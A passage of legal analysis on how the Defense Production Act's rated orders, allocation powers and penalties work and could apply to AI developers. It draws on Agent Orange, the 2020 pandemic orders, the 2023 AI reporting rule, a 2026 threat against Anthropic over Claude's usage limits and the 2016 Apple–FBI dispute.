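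The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System under the rules in 15 CFR part 700, which it most recently adjusted in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). Commerce lets the Defense Department place priority ratings on its own contracts. A defense contracting officer can therefore send a company a rated order, which the company must accept and fill ahead of unrated orders unless an exception applies. Only the president, by contrast, can order the seizure of a plant.

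A valid order needs a rating, a delivery date and an authorized person's signature. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), the order must also state that it is "certified for national defense use" and that the recipient has to follow the rules.

A rated order is either DO or DX. DO is the ordinary rating, which the Defense Department uses routinely. DX is for programs of the highest national priority, and within the department only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve a program for it. A DO order goes ahead of unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of both.

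The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give reasons for a rejection. Some emergency-preparedness orders allow as little as six hours. In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, but he was making a threat and had not sent a rated order.

After accepting, the supplier must arrange its work to meet the delivery date. It has to delay other customers' orders only if it could not otherwise deliver on time. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for what the job requires, and its suppliers must do the same, although small purchases are exempt. For example, a defense contractor with a rated order for a command system could send an AI developer a rated order for access to its model. The developer might then have to send one to the cloud company that rents it servers.

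The supplier may not treat the government worse than other buyers. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids "charging higher prices" or "imposing different terms and conditions than for comparable unrated orders," and the statute contains a similar ban. A developer could not respond to a rated order by writing a stricter usage policy for the Pentagon alone, though this rule does not require it to offer the Pentagon a looser one.

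### When a supplier may say no

A supplier must reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It cannot reject a date because it has already promised the capacity to unrated customers. If several orders of equal rank arrive on the same day and the supplier cannot fill them all, it must accept those with the earliest delivery dates and offer later dates for the rest.

The rules also let a supplier refuse an order in certain cases. One, according to the version reproduced by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, applies when the buyer will not or cannot accept the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, because it sells access to its model under a license whose conditions are a large part of what the customer gets. By that argument, the department would be refusing the regular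 terms if it wanted the model without the usage policy.

The government could argue that "terms of sale or payment" covers only ordinary commercial matters such as price, credit and delivery, not what a buyer does with the product afterward. It could also argue that Anthropic's terms were not "regularly established", as the rule requires, because the company had loosened its policy for government customers. The two red lines are easier to defend than the rest of the policy because the military's version had always contained them. If Anthropic had waived them for another customer, it would have lost much of this defense, since a supplier may use these grounds only if it "does not discriminate among customers".

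A supplier may also refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. This exception would help most against a demand for something new. A developer that sells access to its model but has never sold the weights could say that a copy of the weights is an item it does not supply. It could make the same argument against an order for a version with different training, but the government could reply that it is ordering the same product with an adjustment. Special versions such as Claude Gov weaken the developer's argument a little, because they show that it already adjusts its models for government buyers.

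A related exception lets a company refuse rated orders for things it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for them in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. A developer could use this exception to protect an unreleased model that it runs internally. If it released the model to a few outside customers, it would have to accept rated orders for at least as much capacity as it had supplied to them.

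All of these grounds for rejection apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department that runs the system can instruct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. Commerce can also issue directives that take precedence even over DX orders. A company can ask for relief on grounds of exceptional hardship, or because an order is contrary to the purpose of the Act, but it must comply while it waits. The grounds for rejection, including the one based on a supplier's regular terms of sale, come from Commerce's own rules and not from the statute. Commerce could change them through the usual process of notice and public comment.

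The Act must still authorize any directive Commerce issues, and a company could argue in court that the power to put orders first does not include the power to rewrite their terms.

### Penalties, and protection from other customers

A person who willfully disobeys Title I, or an order under it, faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The general federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine to $200,000 for an organization, which is still trivial for a large AI developer. The regulations also draw on the Selective Service Act, the plant-seizure law that Truman did not use in 1952. That act allows up to three years in prison.

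Prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, which would be hard if the company had openly relied on a plausible reading of the rejection rules. The government could more easily ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that defied the order would be in contempt, and its fines could grow until it complied.

A company that obeys an order may have to break promises to other customers, and Congress has protected it from their claims. The U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (§ 4557) bars liability for damages or penalties for any act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, even if a court later holds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that military priorities during the Vietnam War could excuse an aircraft maker's late deliveries to an airline, even when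 officials had made their requests informally.

This protection also makes obeying a doubtful order the safer course for a company that cares only about its legal exposure. Its customers cannot sue it for obeying, but it may face penalties if it refuses and turns out to be wrong. The section does not provide for the government to compensate customers who lose their supply.

### An example: a rated order for model access

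Suppose a developer has enough computing capacity to provide 1,000 units of model access. It sells 850 units to commercial customers and 50 to a defense contractor under an earlier DO-rated contract. It uses 60 for its own research, and 40 are idle. The Defense Department then sends a DO-rated order for 200 units by 1 March, at the list price and on the developer's ordinary terms.

The developer cannot refuse merely because it is nearly full. It can start with the 40 idle units, but it cannot take the other 160 from the earlier rated contract, because that contract has the same rank and was accepted first. It needs 100 units from commercial customers if it gives up all of its research capacity, or 160 if it gives up none.

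| Use of capacity | Before the order | After, if research gives way | After, if research continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers, unrated | 850 | 750 | 690 |
| Earlier DO-rated contract | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Developer's own research | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Idle | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| New DO-rated order | 0 | 200 | 200 |

If the developer also cuts back its research, commercial customers lose about 12% of their access. If research continues, they lose about 19%. Customers could not recover damages for a shortage that resulted from the order, but one might argue that the extra loss came from the developer's business decision to continue its research, not from the order. The developer could avoid some of the shortage by renting more servers with a rated order of its own. The cloud company's unrated customers would then have to wait, even though they might have no connection with the developer.

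The developer would not necessarily lose money. If the price were $10,000 per unit per month, the government would pay $2 million a month for its 200 units. If the developer cut research to free up capacity, it would lose $1 million in commercial sales. The larger loss might come later, if the displaced customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

A DX rating would change little here, because the developer can fill the order by displacing unrated work. If the department wanted 960 units, only a DX order could displace part of the earlier DO contract.

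The usage policy stays in the contract even though the department's order now takes priority over other customers' orders. Anything the developer trained into the model also stays in place. If the ordinary terms forbid using the model for mass surveillance of Americans, the department is still bound by them. If the department broke those terms, the developer could bring a claim, but standard federal purchasing clauses usually require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. The developer would therefore have no quick way to stop the misuse, and might only receive money long afterward.

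If the department ordered the same 200 units without the usage policy, it would no longer be ordering access on the developer's regular terms. The developer could reject the order for that reason, and Commerce would then have to decide whether to direct the developer to accept it.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done at least 53 times by February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, then revived it, and in December extended it to 30 September 2026. Title I was therefore in force when Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic.

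The next extension was short. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill became law on 2 September, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*.

The annual defense bill is an obvious place for a longer extension, since Congress used the previous year's bill for that purpose. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal year 2027 bill by mid-October. A newer House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, three days before the Defense Production Act expires. Title I will lapse unless that bill or another extends it again.

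If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the military would still have some power to put its orders first, under the Selective Service Act and the other laws behind plant seizures, which do not expire. President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place such orders in 1991, during the Gulf crisis, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed. But the Selective Service Act does not mention services, so the government would have a weaker case for ordering access to a model. Section 4557, which protects suppliers from customers' claims, is permanent but applies only to orders under the Defense Production Act.

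### Would H.R. 7688 narrow the power?

On 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, five House members introduced a bill to renew and revise the Act. The bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April, but in August the Senate still had no matching bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would add a condition to subsection (b) of Title I, alongside the scarcity findings. By its wording, the president could control general distribution in the civilian market only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Defense Department could still send an AI developer an ordinary rated order without any declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the condition more broadly, as a limit on the president's use of Title I as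 a whole.

Even if courts applied the condition to every order, it would probably not stop a president for long. The United States usually has dozens of national emergencies in force, because presidents can renew them every year. The one President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted for decades. An existing emergency would not be enough by itself, since the bill requires the president to use the powers "to address" it, and an emergency about Iranian assets would be a poor reason to order Claude for the whole Defense Department.

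The emergency that President Joe Biden declared in August 2023 would fit better. It concerns the progress of "countries of concern", meaning China, in technologies with military uses, including AI. As long as a president kept it in force, government lawyers could argue that giving American forces the best available model addresses that threat. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 would also require the president to specify Title I as a power to be used, which takes only an executive order. The president could instead declare a new emergency, because the 1976 law does not define the term. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

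The bill would make a smaller change to ordinary orders by deleting "or appropriate" from subsection (a), so that they could cover only contracts the president considers necessary for national defense. A developer with several capable competitors could then argue that its particular model isn't necessary. But the president would still decide, and an official has already said that replacing Claude would be difficult.

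A less noticeable clause could leave AI developers worse off, because it would let the heads of agencies with Title I powers waive or revise their regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. A supplier's right to reject a buyer who will not accept its regular terms exists only in those regulations. An official could argue that waiving that right would speed up a purchase, since negotiating over a usage policy takes time, as the department and Anthropic had found.

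## Compelled orders in practice: Agent Orange, ventilators and AI reporting

Suppliers seem to rarely use their right to reject a rated order. Most rated orders go to companies that wanted the work. Cases where a company didn't want the work, or wanted it on other terms, are much harder to find.

### How common rated orders are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Defense Production Act* (2025) more than 2.5 million priority ratings for fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or roughly 357,000 a year. The total combines several agencies, and in testimony the same day GAO (2025) named seven departments, including Defense. The Defense Department probably accounts for nearly all of the ratings, because an older estimate puts its own orders at about 300,000 a year and other departments use the power far less. Neenan and Nicastro report at least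 73 uses of Title I for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021.

The Defense Department has reported that it puts a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract as a standard clause. The ratings cover the president's aircraft, mine-resistant vehicles and software. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls priority access the Act's "workhorse" but describes the powers to compel a contract and to allocate supplies as largely untested.

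Nobody appears to publish a count of contested orders. Few court cases have been reported, and the best known are about who should bear a loss after the supplier has complied. The 2.5 million ratings are therefore weak evidence about compulsion. A company that has just won a missile contract has little reason to object when that contract takes priority over its other work.

### Agent Orange

During the Vietnam War, the government used the Act to take an industry's entire output. American forces sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange on forests to remove the leaves that hid enemy troops. Military scientists chose the formula, an undiluted mixture of equal parts of two weedkillers that chemical companies already sold to farmers in diluted form. One of the weedkillers, 2,4,5-T, could contain dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, depending on how a company made it.

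The most detailed account of the orders comes from the manufacturers' lawyers, who had an interest in stressing compulsion but support their account with court findings and government documents. According to Frey, Rothfeld and colleagues, in *Brief for Defendants-Appellees on Removal*, virtually all of the contracts had ratings. Even so, the military was running short of the herbicide by late 1966. In January 1967 the agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, who was worried about farmers, suggested dividing the supply between civilian and military users. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, instead asked the White House to give the military all of it.

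He got what he wanted in March, when the Commerce Department issued directives covering the country's whole capacity to make 2,4,5-T. It directed Dow Chemical to deliver 93,000 gallons of Agent Orange a month, all that Dow could make, starting on 3 April. Dow froze its stocks of 2,4,5-T herbicides and told its sales staff they could explain why to customers.

The government also directed the entire domestic supply of an essential ingredient into Agent Orange. A federal judge later found that a refusal by one manufacturer, Diamond, would have been meaningless because the company would have had to close its plant without that ingredient. An AI developer that rents its servers could face similar pressure if the government allocated computing capacity.

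The Wm. T. Thompson Company, a small manufacturer, is the clearest example of a compelled supplier. It declined to bid for Agent Orange contracts, but the government then invoked the Act and required it to supply the herbicide under two contracts, dated April 1967 and May 1968. According to *Wm. T. Thompson Co. v. United States*, the company delivered 333,685 gallons, about 2% of all the Agent Orange made for Vietnam.

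Carter Phillips represented Thompson and a larger manufacturer, Hercules, before the Supreme Court in *Hercules, Incorporated, et al., Petitioners v. United States* (1995). According to the transcript, he said Thompson had stopped making such herbicides before the order came. He said the company's head went to the Defense Department and "begged not to have to do this", but officials refused. Phillips also said the government asked for cost information and then set the price itself.

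Thompson was apparently unwilling for commercial reasons. Schall (1994), in *Hercules Incorporated, Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee*, found no evidence that the company knew of the health risks. Thompson's case therefore shows that the government can make an unwilling company produce something, but it does not involve a company that objected to how the military would use the product.

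### Who paid for the harm

Starting in 1979, veterans and their families sued the manufacturers, alleging that dioxin had caused cancers, miscarriages and birth defects. They could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court had held in 1950 that service members cannot recover damages from it for injuries connected with their service. In May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start, the manufacturers settled for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of this and Thompson about $3.1 million, and together they spent more than $9 million on their defense.

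Hercules and Thompson then asked the government to reimburse them, arguing that it had implicitly promised that its specifications were safe. Thompson also argued that a government that compels production implicitly agrees to cover the producer's losses. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two in 1996 (*Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States*, reproduced by LAW.co). Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that a government that supplies specifications promises that the contractor can do the job by following them, but he saw no promise to pay people whom the finished product might injure. He reasoned that a contracting officer was unlikely to have agreed to unlimited liability, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

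Thompson also relied on section 707 of the Act (now § 4557 of the U.S. Code), which protects companies that obey an order. Rehnquist answered that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". It may give a company a defense if someone sues, but it does not require the government to repay a company that loses or settles.

The Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether the clause protects a company from people injured by its product. The government argued in *Brief for the United States* (Days, Hunger and colleagues, 1995) that the clause protects a company only from customers whose orders the company delays. The appeals court had already taken that view, and the judge in the veterans' case had rejected the clause as a defense to the veterans' claims. Neenan and Nicastro cite the Supreme Court's decision for the rule that the clause gives no blanket immunity against injured third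 parties. A court would probably rule that way, but the decision doesn't establish that rule.

A developer forced to supply a model for a use it had called unsafe could therefore face claims from people the model injured, with no right to reimbursement. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought Hercules and Thompson might be able to prove an implied promise of reimbursement, partly because the companies said they could not have bargained over dangers that only the government knew about. A developer that had publicly described the danger could not easily make this argument. If the government had refused its request for indemnity, it would also struggle to show an implied agreement to provide it.

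Its best protection would probably be the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1988, four years after the settlement. The defense applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. Later claims by veterans against the chemical companies failed because of this defense.

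A developer that had spent months arguing with the Defense Department about a danger would easily satisfy the warning requirement. The specifications requirement would be harder to meet, because the government chose the formula for Agent Orange, whereas an AI developer designs its own model. If the government ordered the model without its usage policy and the model then identified the wrong target, an injured soldier could argue that the fault lay in the developer's design, which the government had never specified. The defense would be stronger if the injury resulted from particular changes to the model that the government had ordered.

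The developer could ask for a written indemnity, which federal law allows for some defense contracts. Phillips conceded that a company under a compulsory order could also ask for one, but said it would have no "leverage" if officials refused.

In a separate case, Vietnamese plaintiffs sued the manufacturers under international law. The government argued that the contractor defense should apply there too, but Judge Jack Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York disagreed. In his 2005 opinion in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*, he wrote that a commercial order, even in wartime, "hardly constitutes 'necessity'". If the order had been illegal under international law, he added, the companies could have refused it, "if necessary by abandoning their businesses." He dismissed the claims because he found the spraying had not violated international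 law at the time. By his reasoning, a rated order would not excuse a developer that knowingly supplied a model for a war crime, but this offers no protection to a developer whose red line rules out a lawful use.

### The pandemic orders of 2020

On 27 March 2020, President Trump told the health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, complaining that the company was "wasting time". GM had spent the previous week preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small company that already made them, and announced that same day that it would use its plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

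On 8 April the health department announced a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, with the first 6,132 due by 1 June. The price was $489.4 million, or about $16,300 per ventilator. GM had not refused to make ventilators, but it and the government had not agreed on a quantity or price. The president's order probably strengthened the government's position in those negotiations. It also helped GM, which could use the rating to get parts ahead of other manufacturers.

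The dispute with 3M came closer to a real refusal. On 2 April Trump directed FEMA to use the Act to buy 3M's N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles. 3M replied that it was already putting the agency's orders first. But the administration had also asked it to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected, warning that health workers there depended on its supplies and that other countries might retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer respirators overall.

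The two sides settled on 6 April. 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factories in China, and the government let it continue exporting to Canada and Latin America. 3M did not announce a price for the imports. That month, the Defense Department awarded 3M a separate $76 million subsidy under another title of the Act to expand production in the United States.

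The government could still stop exports. On 7 April FEMA put into effect a rule that allocated scarce protective equipment to domestic use and let officials hold shipments at the border. It later exempted some established exporters. 3M's objection succeeded because the government chose to accommodate it. The company was objecting to which customers would get the respirators and did not object to how American hospitals would use them.

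Trump's order on meat, signed on 28 April, compelled even less. Many slaughterhouses had closed or slowed down because of outbreaks among their workers, and the order cited an estimate that closing one large beef plant could reduce supply by 10 million servings a day. It gave the agriculture secretary authority under the Act to keep plants running in line with federal health guidance. The order bought no meat, so it had no quantity or contract value, and the secretary followed up with letters to companies and governors instead of rated orders.

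The large processors wanted to stay open, and their trade association had sent the administration a draft of such an order. The order mainly put pressure on local health officials who might close a plant and on workers who were afraid to go in. When the families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had been acting under federal direction. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. The makers of Agent Orange, who could produce actual directives, had won on the same question in 2008.

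### The AI reporting rule of 2023

President Joe Biden applied the Act to AI developers in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Rozenshtein points out that Biden used Title VII, which lets the government gather information, rather than the powers of compulsion in Title I.

The order covered companies developing large general-purpose models that could threaten national security. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including any with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days at full capacity, or about a month at a more realistic 40%.

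Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun requiring these reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting but never finalized it.

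Critics objected on legal and practical grounds. Congress wrote the Act to secure production for national defense, and its information power covers reports needed to administer the Act, including studies of whether industry can meet defense needs. A count of chips and data centers fits that purpose well, but the results of a test for whether a model helps people make pathogens fit it less well, since they concern the danger of a product more than the country's capacity to make it. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". No court ruled on the legal objection.

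The practical objection was that reporting would burden American developers and slow them down. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later the White House described the order's demands on developers as "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation.

The duty to report changed little about a developer's business. The developer did not have to accept a customer, change its usage policy or hand over the weights. It could even report a problem that its tests revealed and release the model without fixing it. A duty to supply gives the developer a customer that it may not want. The 2023 order is useful to the government mainly as evidence that the Act can reach AI companies. Officials would also have learned from the reports which company had the most capable model, which they would need to know before ordering any company to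 supply one.

### Has an order ever removed a limit on use?

No rated order is known to have forced a company to drop a limit on how a customer could use its product. A case could have gone unreported, because a contracting officer and a supplier can settle a dispute by telephone, and outsiders would not necessarily hear of it among millions of orders.

The government has overridden suppliers' objections to other terms. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, natural gas companies were cutting off the utility Pacific Gas and Electric because they feared it could not pay. President Bill Clinton used the Act, together with a natural gas law, to make them keep selling, and President George W. Bush briefly continued the order. The companies' objection was about payment, an ordinary commercial condition, rather than what the utility's customers did with the gas.

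The labels on Agent Orange are the closest thing to a limit on use. The contracts required manufacturers to mark each drum with a three-inch orange band and "[n]o further identification" of its contents. Hercules and Thompson later complained that this kept them from adding information, such as dilution instructions, that might have made the herbicide safer to use. But a label only advises the user, and neither company appears to have asked for a warning at the time and been refused.

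A government lawyer could still cite Thompson's case. The government made the company supply a product it had declined to sell, and also dictated the formula, the label and the price. The lawyer might argue that the government could therefore strike out a usage policy too. The developer's lawyer would answer that Thompson obeyed and sued for reimbursement only decades later. No court in that case had to decide whether the Act had allowed the government to impose those terms.

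## The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

Courts might have had to decide that question in 2026 if Pete Hegseth had carried out the threat he made to Anthropic at the 24 February meeting. He never issued an order, so lawyers could only argue about what one might have required. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein pointed out that the legal answer depends on what the government demands.

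The mildest demand would have been priority access, in which the department gets the same Claude as other customers, but ahead of them. Rozenshtein regards that power as well established, and nobody was disputing it. The argument is about two other demands the department could have made, either for the same model without Anthropic's limits on use or for a model that Anthropic had retrained to stop refusing.

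Reports of the meeting suggest that the threat concerned the contract rather than Claude's training. People familiar with the meeting, quoted in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), described a threat to use the software "anyway" if the company did not agree. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) goes further and describes an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. The court records don't support that, since both red lines were contract terms. Still, Claude might have kept refusing some tasks after the contract changed, and the department would then have had a reason to demand retraining as well.

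### The same model without the usage limits

The government's case depends on the premise that Claude without the usage limits is the same product, with the same weights and capabilities under a different contract. If so, the president could rely on his power to make a capable company accept a contract, or on his power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. One such condition might be that the Defense Department may use the model for any lawful purpose.

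Anthropic's premise would be that the limits on use are part of what it sells. Film distributors similarly treat home and cinema licenses as different products with different prices, even if the disc is identical. By that reasoning, Claude with no limits on use is a product Anthropic offers to nobody, and the government would have to find authority in the Act to order new products.

The facts favor the government on this point, because deleting the two red lines from the contract would not have changed the model. But Anthropic could still have grounds to refuse, because Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and also let it reject an order for something it does not supply, which would apply if the limits are part of the product. To get around both rules, the government would have to argue that the limits are neither terms of sale nor part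 of the product, or have the Commerce Department direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, suggested in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that the government might try to overrule such an objection.

The Commerce Department can override its own rules but not the Act, so a court would have to decide whether the Act gives the president any say over contract terms. Anthropic would argue that Title I concerns the order in which contracts are filled and the quantity supplied. On that reading, the "conditions" of an allocation would govern how a supply is divided and would not allow the government to rewrite a license.

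The government could persuasively answer that a duty to accept a contract means little if the supplier can choose the terms, because the supplier could agree to everything and then charge a hundred times the usual price. Anthropic could reply that the rules already address this, since they protect only terms that a supplier regularly offers and applies without discrimination.

That reply works for two narrow limits, but much less well for a company whose standard terms ban all military use, because accepting it would let the company defeat every defense order by citing its own terms. Congress can hardly have intended that when it let the president compel anyone "he finds to be capable". A developer that sets a few specific limits is therefore in a better position under the Act than one that refuses all military use.

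Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government, though he also quotes Bullock's view that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". One reason for doubt is that presidents have rarely used that language. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that they had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminum and copper with it. The Agent Orange directives of 1967 and the 2020 rule on protective equipment are exceptions. Baker considers the allocation language the kind of broad wording that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching."

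Courts have also become more suspicious of broad wording in statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Rozenshtein notes that the Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Anthropic could argue that a general power to set the terms on which any company sells to the government is also vast, and that the words "upon such conditions" do not clearly grant it.

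The government could answer that Congress passed the Act to let presidents direct industry, and that an order to one supplier over a contract worth up to $200 million is not a major question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a 2025 concurrence that the major questions doctrine does not apply in national security cases. The tariff ruling makes that argument harder to maintain, because the tariffs also rested on a law about foreign threats.

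Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine becomes a bigger obstacle the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product. A demand to drop two contract terms does not go far beyond that. A court could reasonably rule for either side, and the government would have a better chance if it first documented that ordinary priority orders had failed to meet its need.

Anthropic would probably have had to obey before a court ruled on the order. Willful disobedience is a crime under the Act, so Bullock expected the company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. If the court refused, the department would have had unrestricted use of Claude while the case continued. A later ruling for Anthropic could restore the contract terms but not undo any surveillance that had already taken place.

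### A model retrained to comply

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Retraining changes the weights, so the government could no longer say that only the contract was different. Rozenshtein concludes that a retrained model looks much more like a new product. He finds one argument for the government in the Act's text, that officials could describe retraining as the development of critical technology, which the Act counts as a service.

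According to Baker, agencies including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that the Act covers new products and lets them make a company accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. He objects that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law" but isn't.

Past practice gives the agencies some support. Thompson had to make Agent Orange after it had apparently stopped making such herbicides. But the industry already sold the ingredients, and General Motors was preparing to build ventilators before the president's order.

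Whether a model counts as new is partly a matter of degree, because developers routinely adapt their models for customers. One way to judge is by the work the company would have to do. Anthropic could fill an order for access to an existing version of Claude by opening an account. To fill an order for retraining, its staff would have to decide what to change, train the model, test it and judge whether it was fit to use. That is closer to commissioning research from an unwilling researcher. The nearest American precedent is the 2016 dispute over whether Apple had to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

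### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, which belonged to his employer, the county. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone and the county's consent, but it didn't have the passcode. The phone imposed delays between wrong guesses and could erase its data after too many of them.

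On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI, without first hearing from the company. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* directed Apple to disable the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically, and remove any delay the phone's software added between guesses. It suggested that Apple do this with new software that would run only on that phone. Apple could propose another method, and it had five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable.

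Apple was able to comply, but would have had to write software that did not yet exist, which it estimated would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Apple called the software "GovtOS" and considered it too dangerous to create, because criminals or other governments might steal it and adapt it to other phones.

The judge had relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the act requiring the New York Telephone Company to help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialed. Since then, judges have considered how closely a company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether its help is necessary.

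In its reply brief, Apple (2016) argued that the All Writs Act fills gaps in court procedure and does not let judges invent new duties. It said Congress had already dealt with such duties in a 1994 law on electronic surveillance. That law bars police from dictating the design of a communication provider's equipment or services, and it exempts information services from the duty to assist. Even a telephone carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Apple argued that Congress had since debated wider powers and decided against them, and that the government was now seeking those powers from a judge.

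Prosecutors thought that courts had already rejected this argument when telephone companies made it. The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), filed by the U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California, cited a 1980 decision upholding an order that made a telephone company program its computers to trace calls. Prosecutors considered ten employees a small burden for Apple, which had more than 100,000, and they offered to pay. Apple answered that the technicians in the older cases had used functions their companies already had, in one case for less than a minute.

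In a footnote to their brief, the prosecutors suggested that if Apple preferred not to do the programming, it could hand over its source code and the private electronic signature that iPhones require before they will run new software. They cited a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court upheld contempt penalties against a company that had failed to give the FBI assistance, including an encryption key. Apple took this as an implicit threat. If an AI developer resisted retraining its model, the government could similarly offer it the choice of handing over the model weights so that someone else could do the work.

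Apple also made a free-speech argument. It argued that writing code is expression, because there are many ways to write code for the same task and the programmer chooses the language, the structure and the wording of explanatory notes. Apple had taken a public position on privacy when it designed the iPhone's software. The order would have made it write code that reflected the government's opposite view and then sign that code, which Apple regarded as an endorsement.

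The government replied that nobody outside Apple would see the code and that Apple could write it however it liked, as long as it worked. On this view, the order compelled conduct (removing a barrier) and affected speech only incidentally. The prosecutors relied on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that cut off federal money to universities whose law schools denied military recruiters equal access. The schools had objected to the military's policies, but the Court thought the public could distinguish a school's own views from what the law required it to do.

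On 29 February, with the California case still undecided, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government a similar order in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016). The phone belonged to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty in a methamphetamine case. The judge ruled for Apple even though the phone was an older model that the company could already unlock, and Apple had provided such help under court orders at least 70 times.

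His main reason was that a court cannot use the All Writs Act to give the executive a power that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant. If the government were right, he wrote, a court could issue the order even after every member of Congress had voted against a bill to allow it. He also counted acting against its sincere beliefs as a burden on Apple, in addition to the time and money it would spend. At the hearing he had asked whether a court could make a drug company supply lethal injection drugs if the company had a conscientious objection to the death penalty. The government had no ready answer, and later wrote only that it would depend on the law and the facts.

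Neither dispute reached an appeals court, so no higher court has decided whether the government can make a company write software that weakens its own product. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the FBI got into Farook's phone with help from an outside party and the government withdrew its request. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled the original order on 29 March and denied both sides' motions as moot. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc* records that the government filed its request again after losing in New York. The government dropped the matter in April when someone gave it Feng's passcode.

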